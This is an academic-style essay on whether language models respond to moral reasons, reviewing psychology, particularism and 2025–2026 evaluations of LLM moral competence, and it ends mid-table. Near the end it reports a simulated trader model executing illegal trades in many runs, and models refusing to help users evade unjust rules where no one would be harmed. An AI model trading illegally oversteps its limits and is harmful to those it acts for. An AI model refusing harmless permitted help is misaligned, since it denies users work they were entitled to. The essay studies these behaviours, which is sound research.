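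In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), Cillian McHugh and colleagues interviewed people about four scenarios. Participants admitted to having no reasons for their verdicts 17 per cent of the time, and simply repeated that the act was wrong another 9 per cent of the time. In computer versions of the task, 20 per cent of students and 16 per cent of an online sample chose the option admitting that they had no reason. Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, counts this as a successful replication. He also quotes a report by Haidt and Björklund that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts. This is roughly what we would expect if the second task interfered with finding reasons and the verdicts didn't depend on finding them.

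In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), McHugh and colleagues raised another objection to Royzman's method. Someone who ticks a box saying that incest might do harm hasn't shown that her verdict is based on the risk of harm. If it were, she would probably mention harm without a prompt, and she would object to other acts that carry a similar risk. Few participants did both and also endorsed the reason when asked. When the researchers excluded only those few, dumbfounding reappeared.

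This objection is about *basing*, the relation between a judgement and the reasons for which someone holds it. A person can have a good reason available for her verdict, and even sincerely agree with it, while the verdict comes from something else. The dumbfounding studies therefore don't clearly support the responsiveness view. Someone who can't explain her verdict about Julie and Mark may be responding to a real reason, as the tactful person does, or she may just feel disgust.

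Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) provide better evidence in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, because they could identify which features the verdicts depended on. They asked people online to rate how permissible it was to harm someone in a series of dilemmas. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one respect, and each pair tested one of three principles. When someone's ratings followed a principle, the researchers asked that person to justify rating the two dilemmas differently.

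| Principle | People who gave an adequate justification |
|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than the same harm by omission | 81% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse than the same harm without contact | 60% |
| Harm as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm as a foreseen side effect | 32% |

So most of those whose verdicts followed the third principle could not state it. They distinguished reliably between using a person's death to save others and merely foreseeing it. Many philosophers think this distinction matters morally, so these participants seem to have been receptive to a moral reason they could not articulate. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, name studies like these as a central motivation for the view that moral judgement is largely intuitive. Some participants could state the contact principle but refused to endorse it. Their verdicts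 varied with a feature they thought irrelevant on reflection, which is the kind of mistake that articulacy helps people find.

### Why a network might not need principles

John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would give the wrong answer in some cases. McDowell thought that a virtuous person sees what a situation requires through a kind of perceptual ability.

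Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but the borrowing may give me no reason if I find out that you stole the book from the library. People's enjoyment of an event is usually a reason to hold it, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public execution makes the execution worse.

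As Semler reports, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots can't replicate moral judgement because nobody can codify morality in a complete set of rules, and so nobody can program it. Semler replies that this is an engineering difficulty, and that an artificial agent doesn't need to follow a set of moral rules. This seems right, because developers train a neural network on examples instead of programming moral rules into it.

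A network can also represent the kind of reversal that Dancy describes. Let *p* be 1 if a crowd enjoys an event and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s* be 1 if the event consists in someone's suffering. A model that gives each feature a fixed weight must count enjoyment the same way every time. Now add one intermediate unit,

*h* = max(0, *p* + *s* − 1),

which is 1 only when both features are present, and let enjoyment contribute *p* − 2*h* to the verdict. Enjoyment at a concert then counts +1 in favour and enjoyment at an execution counts 1 against. Larger networks have a great many such units, and training sets their weights.

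In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), Marcello Guarini trained a small network on descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, each with a motive or a consequence, such as Jill killing Jack in self-defence. The training examples were labelled but included no principles, and the network classified many new cases plausibly. Guarini was more doubtful about reclassification. When people notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, they look for a difference that would justify this, and they revise one of the verdicts if they can't find any. This is hard to do without something like a principle.

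Guarini's descriptions contained little besides acts, motives and consequences, so the network never had to find the morally relevant features among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The network's success also doesn't show that Dancy is right. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that if right acts shared no pattern, nobody could learn to recognise new ones from a limited number of examples. A network that generalises well has presumably found some pattern, though it may be too complicated for anyone to state as a rule.

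Peter Railton argues that people learn morality in much this way. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust and reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. Infants hear a great deal of speech and show surprise at odd sequences of sounds, and language networks have picked up grammatical structure just by learning to predict text. These findings count against the view, once held by linguists, that children must be born with a grammar because they hear too little speech to learn one. Infants also learn to predict people. By about nine months they can work out what someone is trying to do, and later they understand that others may want or believe different things. By the age of three or four, they question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes needless harm, which is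 good evidence that they aren't merely repeating what adults have told them.

Railton suggests that artificial systems might use similar general-purpose learning to extract the ethically relevant structure of situations. He argues that such learning is possible, which leaves open whether any given network has done it. The comparison with infants is also imperfect, because infants depend on the people whose behaviour they are learning to predict, and they find out directly who helps and who hurts.

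### Tracking a reason and treating it as one

The main objection to crediting a network with responsiveness is that its verdicts may track a moral reason without the network's treating it as one. The crudest way for this to happen is that the network tracks something else that usually accompanies the reason. Suppose a verdict classifier labels short descriptions as "cruel" or "not cruel", and suppose it goes by whether the word "screamed" appears. We can vary the word and the suffering independently:

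| | Someone suffers | Nobody suffers |
|---|---|---|
| "Screamed" appears | He twisted her arm until she screamed. | He pushed her on the swing until she screamed with laughter. |
| "Screamed" doesn't appear | He twisted her arm until the bone broke. | He pushed her on the swing until she got bored. |

In ordinary text, screaming and suffering often go together. If 96 of 100 test descriptions fall in the top left and bottom right cells, the classifier gets 96 per cent right. If each cell has 25 descriptions, the classifier gets 50 per cent right, which is no better than guessing.

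The pattern of answers is more informative than the score:

| Descriptions that the system calls cruel | What its verdicts appear to depend on |
|---|---|
| Both about the arm | The suffering |
| Both with "screamed" | The word |
| Only the arm with "screamed" | Both together, so it misses quiet suffering |
| All except the quiet swing | Either one, so it also condemns happy screaming |
| All four, or none | Neither |

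Real systems usually give graded answers. Suppose the probability of "cruel" is 0.95 for the screaming arm case, 0.60 for the quiet one, 0.35 for the screaming swing case and 0.05 for the quiet one. We can measure the effect of each factor by averaging the two differences that it makes:

effect of suffering = [(0.95 − 0.35) + (0.60 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.575,

effect of the word = [(0.95 − 0.60) + (0.35 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.325.

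This system responds to suffering, but the word "screamed" still has more than half as much influence as the suffering does. Some of that influence may be justified, because a scream is evidence of pain, and people rely on it too. If we know only that he did something to her and she screamed, we can reasonably suspect cruelty. The mistake is to keep counting the scream as evidence of pain once it is clear from the description that she was laughing.

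Even if a system shows the best pattern, condemning both arm cases and neither swing case, the explanation could be a bad one. The system might be reacting to the word "twisted", so a proper test needs many descriptions that break the link between the suffering and each such cue. A system's verdicts can also depend on the suffering itself in the wrong way. Suppose descriptions of severe pain make a program crash, and a backup routine prints "cruel" whenever it crashes. The program's verdicts would depend on suffering and fit the best pattern, but the suffering would produce them only by accident, as in the case of the nephew in the car.

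A sadist who searches the internet for videos of torture also tracks suffering, perhaps more accurately than most decent people, but he treats it as a reason to keep watching. So treating suffering as a moral reason must involve more than detecting it. One sign that a system treats suffering this way is that it counts suffering against an act without always letting it decide the matter. If a surgeon has to set a broken bone without an anaesthetic to save the patient's arm, the patient suffers badly, but the surgeon isn't cruel. A system that only detected suffering would get this case wrong. One that treated suffering as a moral reason would let the benefit to the patient outweigh it, but not if the surgeon had an anaesthetic and didn't bother to use it.

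### Whether a machine could act on a reason

Semler argues that none of the three components of reasons-responsiveness (sensitivity, recognising reasons as reasons, and regulative control) requires consciousness. The first two are separable, since someone might know that pain counts against an act but struggle to recognise pain in people's faces. For Semler, an agent treats information as a reason if that information functions as a reason when the agent evaluates possible actions, whatever the agent feels.

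Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler answers that people often do what they think is right while feeling no pull, or while feeling pulled the other way. Semler adds that we wouldn't call someone unresponsive to reasons if we discovered that feelings had played no part in a series of their good decisions. This reply is persuasive about single decisions, but Véliz could still say that people who feel no pull on one occasion learned what matters by feeling it on others.

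A Kantian would object instead that acting in line with a reason isn't the same as acting on it. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because it is profitable, not because it is honest. Arpaly, who is not an orthodox Kantian, adds that even if pursuing profit always led to fair prices, his fairness would still seem accidental, like the good taste of someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal. If she is right, reliability can't turn acting in line with a reason into acting on it. Some Kantians are content for machines merely to act in line with moral reasons. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu concedes that AI systems aren't moral agents. She argues that they could still behave as Kant's theory requires, because language models' sensitivity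 to context plays a role similar to practical judgement in people.

The Kantian complaint is mainly about action and moral worth. It threatens moral knowledge in machines only if it also applies to judgements. A Kantian could claim that someone judges an act wrong *for* a reason only if she takes the reason to justify her verdict, and that this requires reflection. That would turn the responsiveness view into the demanding view.

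But if taking a reason to justify a verdict is itself a judgement that a person makes for a reason, she must also take that second reason to justify that judgement, and so on for ever. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Arpaly and Schroeder (2012) make a related point in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons*. People deliberate for reasons, for instance when they stop to consider an objection because it looks serious. If they had to deliberate about a reason before they could respond to it, they could never begin to deliberate.

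At some point, then, even the most reflective person responds to a reason without deliberating about it. This leaves open whether a subject that could never deliberate could respond to reasons. Gudmunsen thinks it could, and imagines a person who can't speak and has no concepts for moral reasons, but whose sympathy, or long practice in imitating others, leads them to respond to the right things. Cullity's second condition makes the example harder to assess. It is difficult to say how this person differs from a very good detector if nothing seems to them to be a reason, but if there seems to them to be a reason to help, they already do a little of what the demanding view requires.

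## Testing whether language models respond to moral reasons

Researchers now take hundreds of cases, change facts that matter morally and facts that don't, and see which changes affect a language model's answers. The example of the twisted arm does this on a small scale by varying the scream and the injury independently. Published results seem to conflict. In one experiment, unpleasant stories about things like a bad smell made some models more likely to choose the wrong act. In another, the same stories had little effect on which facts models picked out as morally relevant.

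### What a test has to rule out

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for such tests in *Nature*, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They argue that existing tests measure moral performance and can't establish moral competence. The difference matters in practice because a model that answers acceptably for bad reasons may stop doing so when circumstances change.

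A language model may copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) attributes the name *facsimile problem* to Haas and colleagues. Since models have been trained on the famous dilemmas and the commentary on them, the remedy is to write new cases. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where the co-author Joshua May teaches, mentions one in which artificial insemination makes a father "his own half-brother". Presumably this means he becomes his own child's half-brother, which would happen if his father donated the sperm. The case resembles incest, about which people have written a great deal, but nobody in it has sex with a relative, so a model that raised the usual objections to incest would be reacting to the resemblance.

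Moral cases also have many details, only some of which matter morally. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want test cases in which testers can change both the morally relevant details and the irrelevant ones. They also want testers to repeat each case in different wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

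Testing whether a model responds to moral reasons requires deciding which features of a case are morally relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists factors that shift people's judgements, including how closely the people involved are related and how directly someone causes a harm. Many utilitarians would say that neither matters in itself, and many other people would say that both do. A model that ignores family ties might therefore be missing a moral reason, or it might be right to ignore them. The safest tests vary details that nobody would consider morally relevant, such as the day of the week.

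The last difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures, and Haas and colleagues think this may call for an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism is a bigger problem for deciding which verdicts are correct than for finding out what they depend on. A model that judges eating with the left hand differently in India and America may be responding to a real difference in custom.

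### Finding what matters in a cluttered case

In most published test cases, someone has already partly separated the morally relevant details from the rest. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 papers they reviewed gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find those details. In the others, an author had left out most of the irrelevant details, used words such as "steal" or "save" that signal what is at stake, and often ended with a choice between two acts. A reader can also assume that every detail in such a short story is there for a reason.

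In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this help matters. They asked six models to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why each mattered, reach a conclusion and identify any missing information. Ordinary people recruited online did the same. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of the five tasks. They were not told to look for answers written by a machine.

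The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. The second used 12 new cases, stripped of morally loaded language, with the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and also included answers by professional philosophers. From the judges' choices, the researchers estimated a number β for each source of answers, with ordinary people set at 0. The chance that a model's answer beats an ordinary person's is then

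Pr(model preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−β)).

The table gives β for listing the relevant features, with the corresponding chance of winning. A dash means the difference from ordinary people was not statistically significant.

| | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
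| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not included | – |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The drop is real, but even the worst model would have won about two comparisons in five. The drop was also limited to finding and weighing the relevant features. On the new cases, no model did significantly worse than ordinary people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion.

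The cause of the drop is hard to determine because the new cases were unfamiliar, neutrally worded and cluttered all at once, and there were only 12 of them. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, which may mean that training in philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or that the judges couldn't recognise a better analysis.

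The design can show that people find a model's list of considerations worse when the case is messy, but not that the model's verdict depends on the items in the list.

### Stories that shouldn't matter

Psychologists have found that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they are next to a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in four models. They collected 30 short stories, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and put one before each moral case. In one of the unpleasant stories, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They left out anything serious enough to excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

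In the main experiment, the model had to choose between two acts by answering "A" or "B", with no room to reason. Shaw and colleagues measured the probability that it gave to the act that followed a common moral rule, such as not deceiving anyone, as a share of the probability it gave to both acts:

*p*(follows the rule) / [*p*(follows the rule) + *p*(breaks the rule)].

The largest effects came in 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

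| | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Shaw and colleagues report shifts of over 30 per cent, a figure other researchers often repeat. It comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose average fell by just under 30 percentage points, or 31 per cent of its starting value. More than two-thirds of that fall also occurred with neutral stories, so most of it seems to have been caused by having extra text before the question. Unpleasantness itself affected Qwen more than Llama, lowering Qwen's average by nearly 13 points relative to the neutral stories. The average for GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, hardly changed.

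The question was also about which act the models *would* do, and it followed a story about what had just happened to "you". When Qwen reasoned first, the effect shrank but did not disappear. In one case, Qwen wrote that a bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. It was apparently predicting what an annoyed person would do, and a model can predict that someone will act badly while still representing the act as bad.

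That can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the models judged other people's acts, and unpleasant stories raised the average probability that Qwen gave to "It's wrong" from 12 to 33 per cent, while neutral stories raised it to 17 per cent. Nothing in the unpleasant stories made the acts any worse, so the verdicts that these stories changed were not safe, even if they were correct without the stories.

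If changing the story changes the model's answer, something other than the moral reasons is affecting it. If the answer stays the same, it might depend on the moral reasons or on some other feature that the experimenters didn't change.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change depending on whether the question asked about acting or not acting. The bias towards "no" is plainly a failure to respond to moral reasons, because the wording of the question does not change the options. The bias towards inaction is less clearly a failure. Most people in the experiment by Cushman and colleagues could justify treating harmful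 acts as worse than harmful omissions, so a model that favours inaction may be giving too much weight to a real moral consideration.

### A thousand cases, with and without noise

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, ran a much larger test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They no longer used human judges, and instead compared what each model picked out as important in a case before and after irrelevant material was added. They reasoned that a model that really picks out what matters should pick out much the same things both times.

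They had GPT-5.4 generate over 4,000 cases and kept 1,000, covering 50 combinations of moral concerns in four areas of life, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They then added noise in three ways:

- They put one of Shaw's stories in front of the case.
- They added irrelevant details to the case itself, including some that would matter morally in other circumstances. Two experts checked a sample of 30 and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.
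- They placed the case after an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version, with plenty of room to reason. Another network turned each feature into a list of numbers, so that features with similar meanings had a high cosine. To compare a list *A* from the clean case with a list *B* from the noisy one, the researchers found the closest match in *B* for each feature in *A* and averaged the results:

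similarity(*A*, *B*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ max cos(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the features *a* in *A*, and the maximum is over the features *b* in *B*. They also did this in the other direction.

Average similarity between the noisy and clean lists ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the noisy lists were about the same moral matters as the clean ones, though the noise often changed how many features a model listed. A model with half a billion parameters did much worse. Some of its scores were no higher than those for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect serious failures.

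It may still miss small but important ones. Suppose a model lists ten features of Anna's case, and noise makes it replace "the stranger could die" with something trivial. If the other nine features each have a match of 0.85 and the missing one has a best match of 0.60, the average is

(9 × 0.85 + 0.60)/10 = 0.825,

which is well within the range that the researchers count as stable. Yet the model has lost the one fact that settles what Anna should do.

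Kilov and colleagues accept that stability isn't enough for moral sensitivity, because a model that wrote the same vague list for every case would get a perfect score for stability. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that models do well on clean cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, one of the researchers, concludes that models can identify what is morally relevant despite the noise and that moral sensitivity in short texts looks basically solved, but he allows that the test may be too easy.

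### Why the results differ

The three studies asked for different things, from different models, and measured them differently.

| | Task | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Analyse a case in five steps | Six models from 2024 and early 2025 | Which answer people preferred |
| Shaw and colleagues | Choose between two acts, mostly without reasoning | Three small models and GPT-4.1 | Probability of following a moral rule |
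| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | List the relevant features, with reasoning | Eight models from 2026 | Similarity to the same model's list for the clean case |

For capable models, the results in the second and third rows hardly conflict. The stories barely affected GPT-4.1 even when it couldn't reason, and the newer models in the third row could reason. Shaw's large effects came from models with three or four billion parameters, and reasoning reduced the effects.

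The first and third rows differ partly because models improved in between, but they also measure different things. If a model overlooks the same important fact in the clean and the noisy version, its two lists will be very similar, though a human judge might well prefer someone else's. The 2026 result includes no comparison with people, so it is compatible with models being consistently worse than people at finding what matters.

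The most important difference is between listing considerations and choosing an act. A person can list the reasons for and against taking a job and then take it for a reason not on the list. In the 2026 study, models only listed considerations. The results are good evidence that capable models represent morally relevant facts in a fairly stable way, which Semler's first component of responsiveness requires, but they do not show whether those facts control anything the models do.

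### Marking the moral analysis

MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues (2025), tests models on whole moral analyses. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a test of how models reason, unlike tests that mostly measure outcomes. The benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas, half of them public. For each, philosophers wrote a marking scheme of roughly 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether the answer considers a certain person's interests. The model writes an analysis, and another language model judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

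Zhu and Lazar doubted that this meant the models were bad at moral reasoning. Nobody knows what a philosopher would score, because no philosopher wrote an analysis for marking. An analysis can also be good without mentioning everything in someone else's marking scheme. So they asked the models to write a marking scheme, as the philosophers had, and checked how much of the human scheme the models' version covered.

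| | Human criteria covered by the model's scheme | Score for the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

They also found that many criteria in the human schemes did not follow the instructions, which said that each criterion should be something most good answers would include. Some demanded a particular line of argument, and others combined several points. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its work. The revision changed 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent, although their answers were the same.

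Some of this rise is unsurprising, since broader criteria are easier to meet. How much the loosening matters depends on whether the stricter versions tested something that a good moral analysis needs. Little would be lost by loosening a criterion that required an answer to call a policy "suitable and humane", for instance. But loosening one that required the answer to explain how a consideration affects the conclusion might remove the part that tests reasoning. Zhu and Lazar mention both kinds of requirement among the reasons why human criteria were harder to satisfy. There is no sign that the two models that rewrote the criteria favoured themselves, because their own scores rose by about as much as the other models' did.

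A weakness of coverage is that a model's score rises when it includes what the philosophers included, but doesn't fall when it includes much else. In a sample of 100 cases, the models' schemes contained more than twice as many unmatched considerations as the human ones. Zhu and Lazar count this in the models' favour, and many of the additions do seem relevant, such as whether someone would be humiliated. But the largest group concerned practical wisdom and framing, including general advice such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar grant that critics may not regard all of it as substantive moral content.

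Llama 3.2 3B shows how little coverage implies about verdicts. Its marking schemes covered 81 per cent of what the philosophers thought mattered. Yet it seems to be the same model whose choices in easy cases became so much worse when Shaw and colleagues put a short story in front of them. It had evidently stored a good deal of information about what matters morally, and that information didn't reliably control what it chose. (The tasks differ in other ways too, since the model had to choose without writing anything first.)

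Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge that a marking scheme reveals from the ability to organise that knowledge into a sound argument. They say that a model could do well on their test but fail in messier settings, and that their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations. On the divided view, this leaves open the most important question about understanding, because the third of Hills's abilities is to draw the conclusion *from* the reason.

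### Coherence instead of agreement

Comparing a model's moral judgments with people's is useful only if the people's answers are worth matching. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so testers should instead assess whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model would give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make understandable mistakes. Only 28 of the 69 papers in their survey examined consistency, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range.

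Lazar distinguishes two kinds of moral competence. *Local* competence is reasoning well about a single case by finding the relevant features, connecting them with reasons and reaching a sensible conclusion. *Global* competence is reasoning that holds together across cases. It includes giving the same answer to the same input (consistency), giving the same answer after an irrelevant change (robustness), and giving answers that make sense together after relevant changes (coherence). Lazar thinks that local competence in written cases is solved or solvable, and that models now fall short on coherence.

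To test coherence, Lazar and two collaborators built 100 "ladders" of seven statements each. Each step up a ladder improves the option by adding more of something, such as lives saved. When asked directly, models put the steps in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the models choose repeatedly between each step and an unrelated statement. A coherent chooser should pick the higher steps at least as often as the lower ones. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, and a model with only pretraining scored 10 per cent.

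The gap between 97 per cent and 80 per cent suggests that the models can recognise that one option is better than another, but that this doesn't always affect their choices when the two options aren't side by side. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since each step had only 20 trials against each alternative, and a single reversal can spoil a ladder. Not all the statements were moral, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether the models respond to moral reasons.

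Libert and colleagues propose a stricter test, using choices in simulated jobs. One model monitors an industrial site where a leak is getting worse. It has been instructed to wait for legal review, but an engineer wants it to act at once. Another must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. A third works for a financial company and must decide whether to answer a user's question about data or only link to the privacy policy. In each job, the model either takes a certain action or doesn't, and both options are defensible.

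The researchers wrote each case in five wordings with the same facts and at five levels of seriousness. In the elderly customer's case, for example, the extra cost rises from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. In further versions, new information settles the matter, because everyone involved wants the same thing and the relevant authority permits it. They ran every ambiguous version 100 times and every settled version 20 times. Let *p* be the proportion of runs in which a model takes the action. Four scores then measure whether its choices form a coherent policy:

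| Condition | What it requires | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | *p* stays the same when only the wording changes | 1 if it never changes, 0 if the wordings split as evenly as possible between never and always |
| Monotonicity | As the case gets more serious, *p* doesn't go up and then down, or the reverse | Distance from the first *p* to the last, divided by the total movement, with an allowance for chance |
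| Decisiveness | *p* is close to 0 or 1 | 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels |
| Pareto viability | The model takes the better option when everyone agrees on it | 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the proportion of correct choices |

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four, so a model that fails completely on one condition gets 0. (A negative fourth score counts as 0.)

None of the nine models did consistently well. Their average scores across the three jobs ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak but 0.21 on the privacy question. For eight of the models, changing the wording shifted *p* by more than 50 percentage points for at least one level of one case, and the largest shift for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points.

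The difficulty of the cases does not explain a difference of 99 points between wordings. Someone torn between two defensible options may well choose differently on different days, but a model that was merely torn would give similarly mixed answers under every wording. This model almost always acted when the case was put one way and almost never did when it was put another way, so its choice depended on something in the wording that was not a moral reason.

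GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were tested in both this study and the 1,000-case test. All three listed similar moral features with and without noise, but had wording effects of at least 55 points when they had to act. So a model can consistently identify the same morally relevant features even though its choice of action changes with the wording. The comparison isn't exact, because one study added irrelevant material, while the other rephrased the whole case and used dilemmas chosen to be evenly balanced. A model might still judge an easy case like Anna's correctly in any wording.

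Libert and colleagues describe two possible explanations for why a model's answers change with the wording. The model may have an underlying policy, with the wording introducing errors, or it may have no underlying policy. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers from one hidden number, which favours the first explanation for the subjects they tested, but they tested no moral subjects.

A model's behaviour can also depend on its settings. In a separate test with a simulated stock trader, Libert and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5 per cent of runs at the lowest setting and 53 per cent at a middle one, although the network was the same in both. To judge whether "the model" is reliable, a reliabilist therefore has to decide whether the relevant process includes the temperature, which is the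 generality problem again.

### Coherent but unresponsive

A perfect coherence score wouldn't establish responsiveness to moral reasons either. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the leak case. According to Libert and colleagues, several of the high scorers on this case deferred to the engineer however much damage the leak threatened, and changed their answer when new information settled the matter. A short rule could produce the same answers, and so could an answer table with an entry for every wording at every level. The researchers present coherence only as a minimum that a system must meet before anyone can align it with a particular set of values, and they warn that training models to score well might make them rigid.

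Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed this rigidity in the privacy case. It answered the user's question almost every time, so it received the highest possible score for decisiveness. It still answered after being told that the company's internal documents contained errors and that the user would prefer to read the policy online. It consistently favored openness but did not respond when the reasons for openness no longer applied.

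The same study contains some of the better evidence for responsiveness. When the extra cost to the elderly customer rose from a trivial fee to half her pension, Claude's rate of recommending the expensive plan fell from 96 to 2 per cent. In the leak case, every model that wasn't already intervening almost every time intervened more often as the threatened harm grew. These changes are in the right direction and follow something that clearly matters morally. But Claude might have been reacting only to a large number. To be sure that it was responding to the burden on the customer, one would also have to vary the price and the burden separately, for example by offering the same expensive plan to someone rich.

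Lazar describes another test in which the output ought to change. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help users get around rules. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would harm nobody. In others, the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, and Grok helped in both. Claude and Gemini distinguished them better. OpenAI's models and Grok would have scored very well on a test that only added irrelevant noise, because their behaviour was so stable, but it was stable partly because they ignored whether the rule deserved obedience.

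A convincing test would therefore combine the two approaches, using the same cases and the same model to check that verdicts change when, and only when, the moral facts change. It would also need newer models, because companies have released stronger ones since the studies ended, and irrelevant stories already affected the more capable models much less.

A model's explanation of its verdict may not be the real reason it reached that verdict. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none checked whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts. A model could do very well in these studies by reaching a verdict first and then generating a good argument for it.

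## Whether stated moral reasoning produces the verdict

In Anna's case, a reasoning model might write that the stranger could die and that the friend would lose only half an hour, and conclude that Anna may stop. A language model produces one token at a time, and the text it has already written is part of the input for the next token. The written considerations can therefore affect the verdict, but they don't necessarily do so. The text could be the process that produces the verdict, like the intermediate lines when someone does long multiplication on paper. It could be a partial record, if the network also relies on considerations that it never writes down. Or it could be a justification for a verdict that the network had reached before it wrote anything.

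Moral reasoning written before a verdict might only justify it, because a network can reach an answer internally and then write out steps that lead there. Reasoning written after the verdict can't have produced it, though it might accurately describe what did.

### What Kohlberg's stages can show

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the chemist won't lower the price. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why. He sorted people into six stages by the reasons they gave, not by whether they said yes or no. He thought everyone goes through the stages in the same order, though few people reach the last one.

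Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used the stages to ask whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, the trolley problem and one about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They posed each dilemma in three ways: on its own, with an instruction to think step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 answers. The table shows their results beside the rough figures they use for human adults, with an invented example of each kind of reason.

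| Stage | Typical reason about Heinz | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison. | 0% | 5% |
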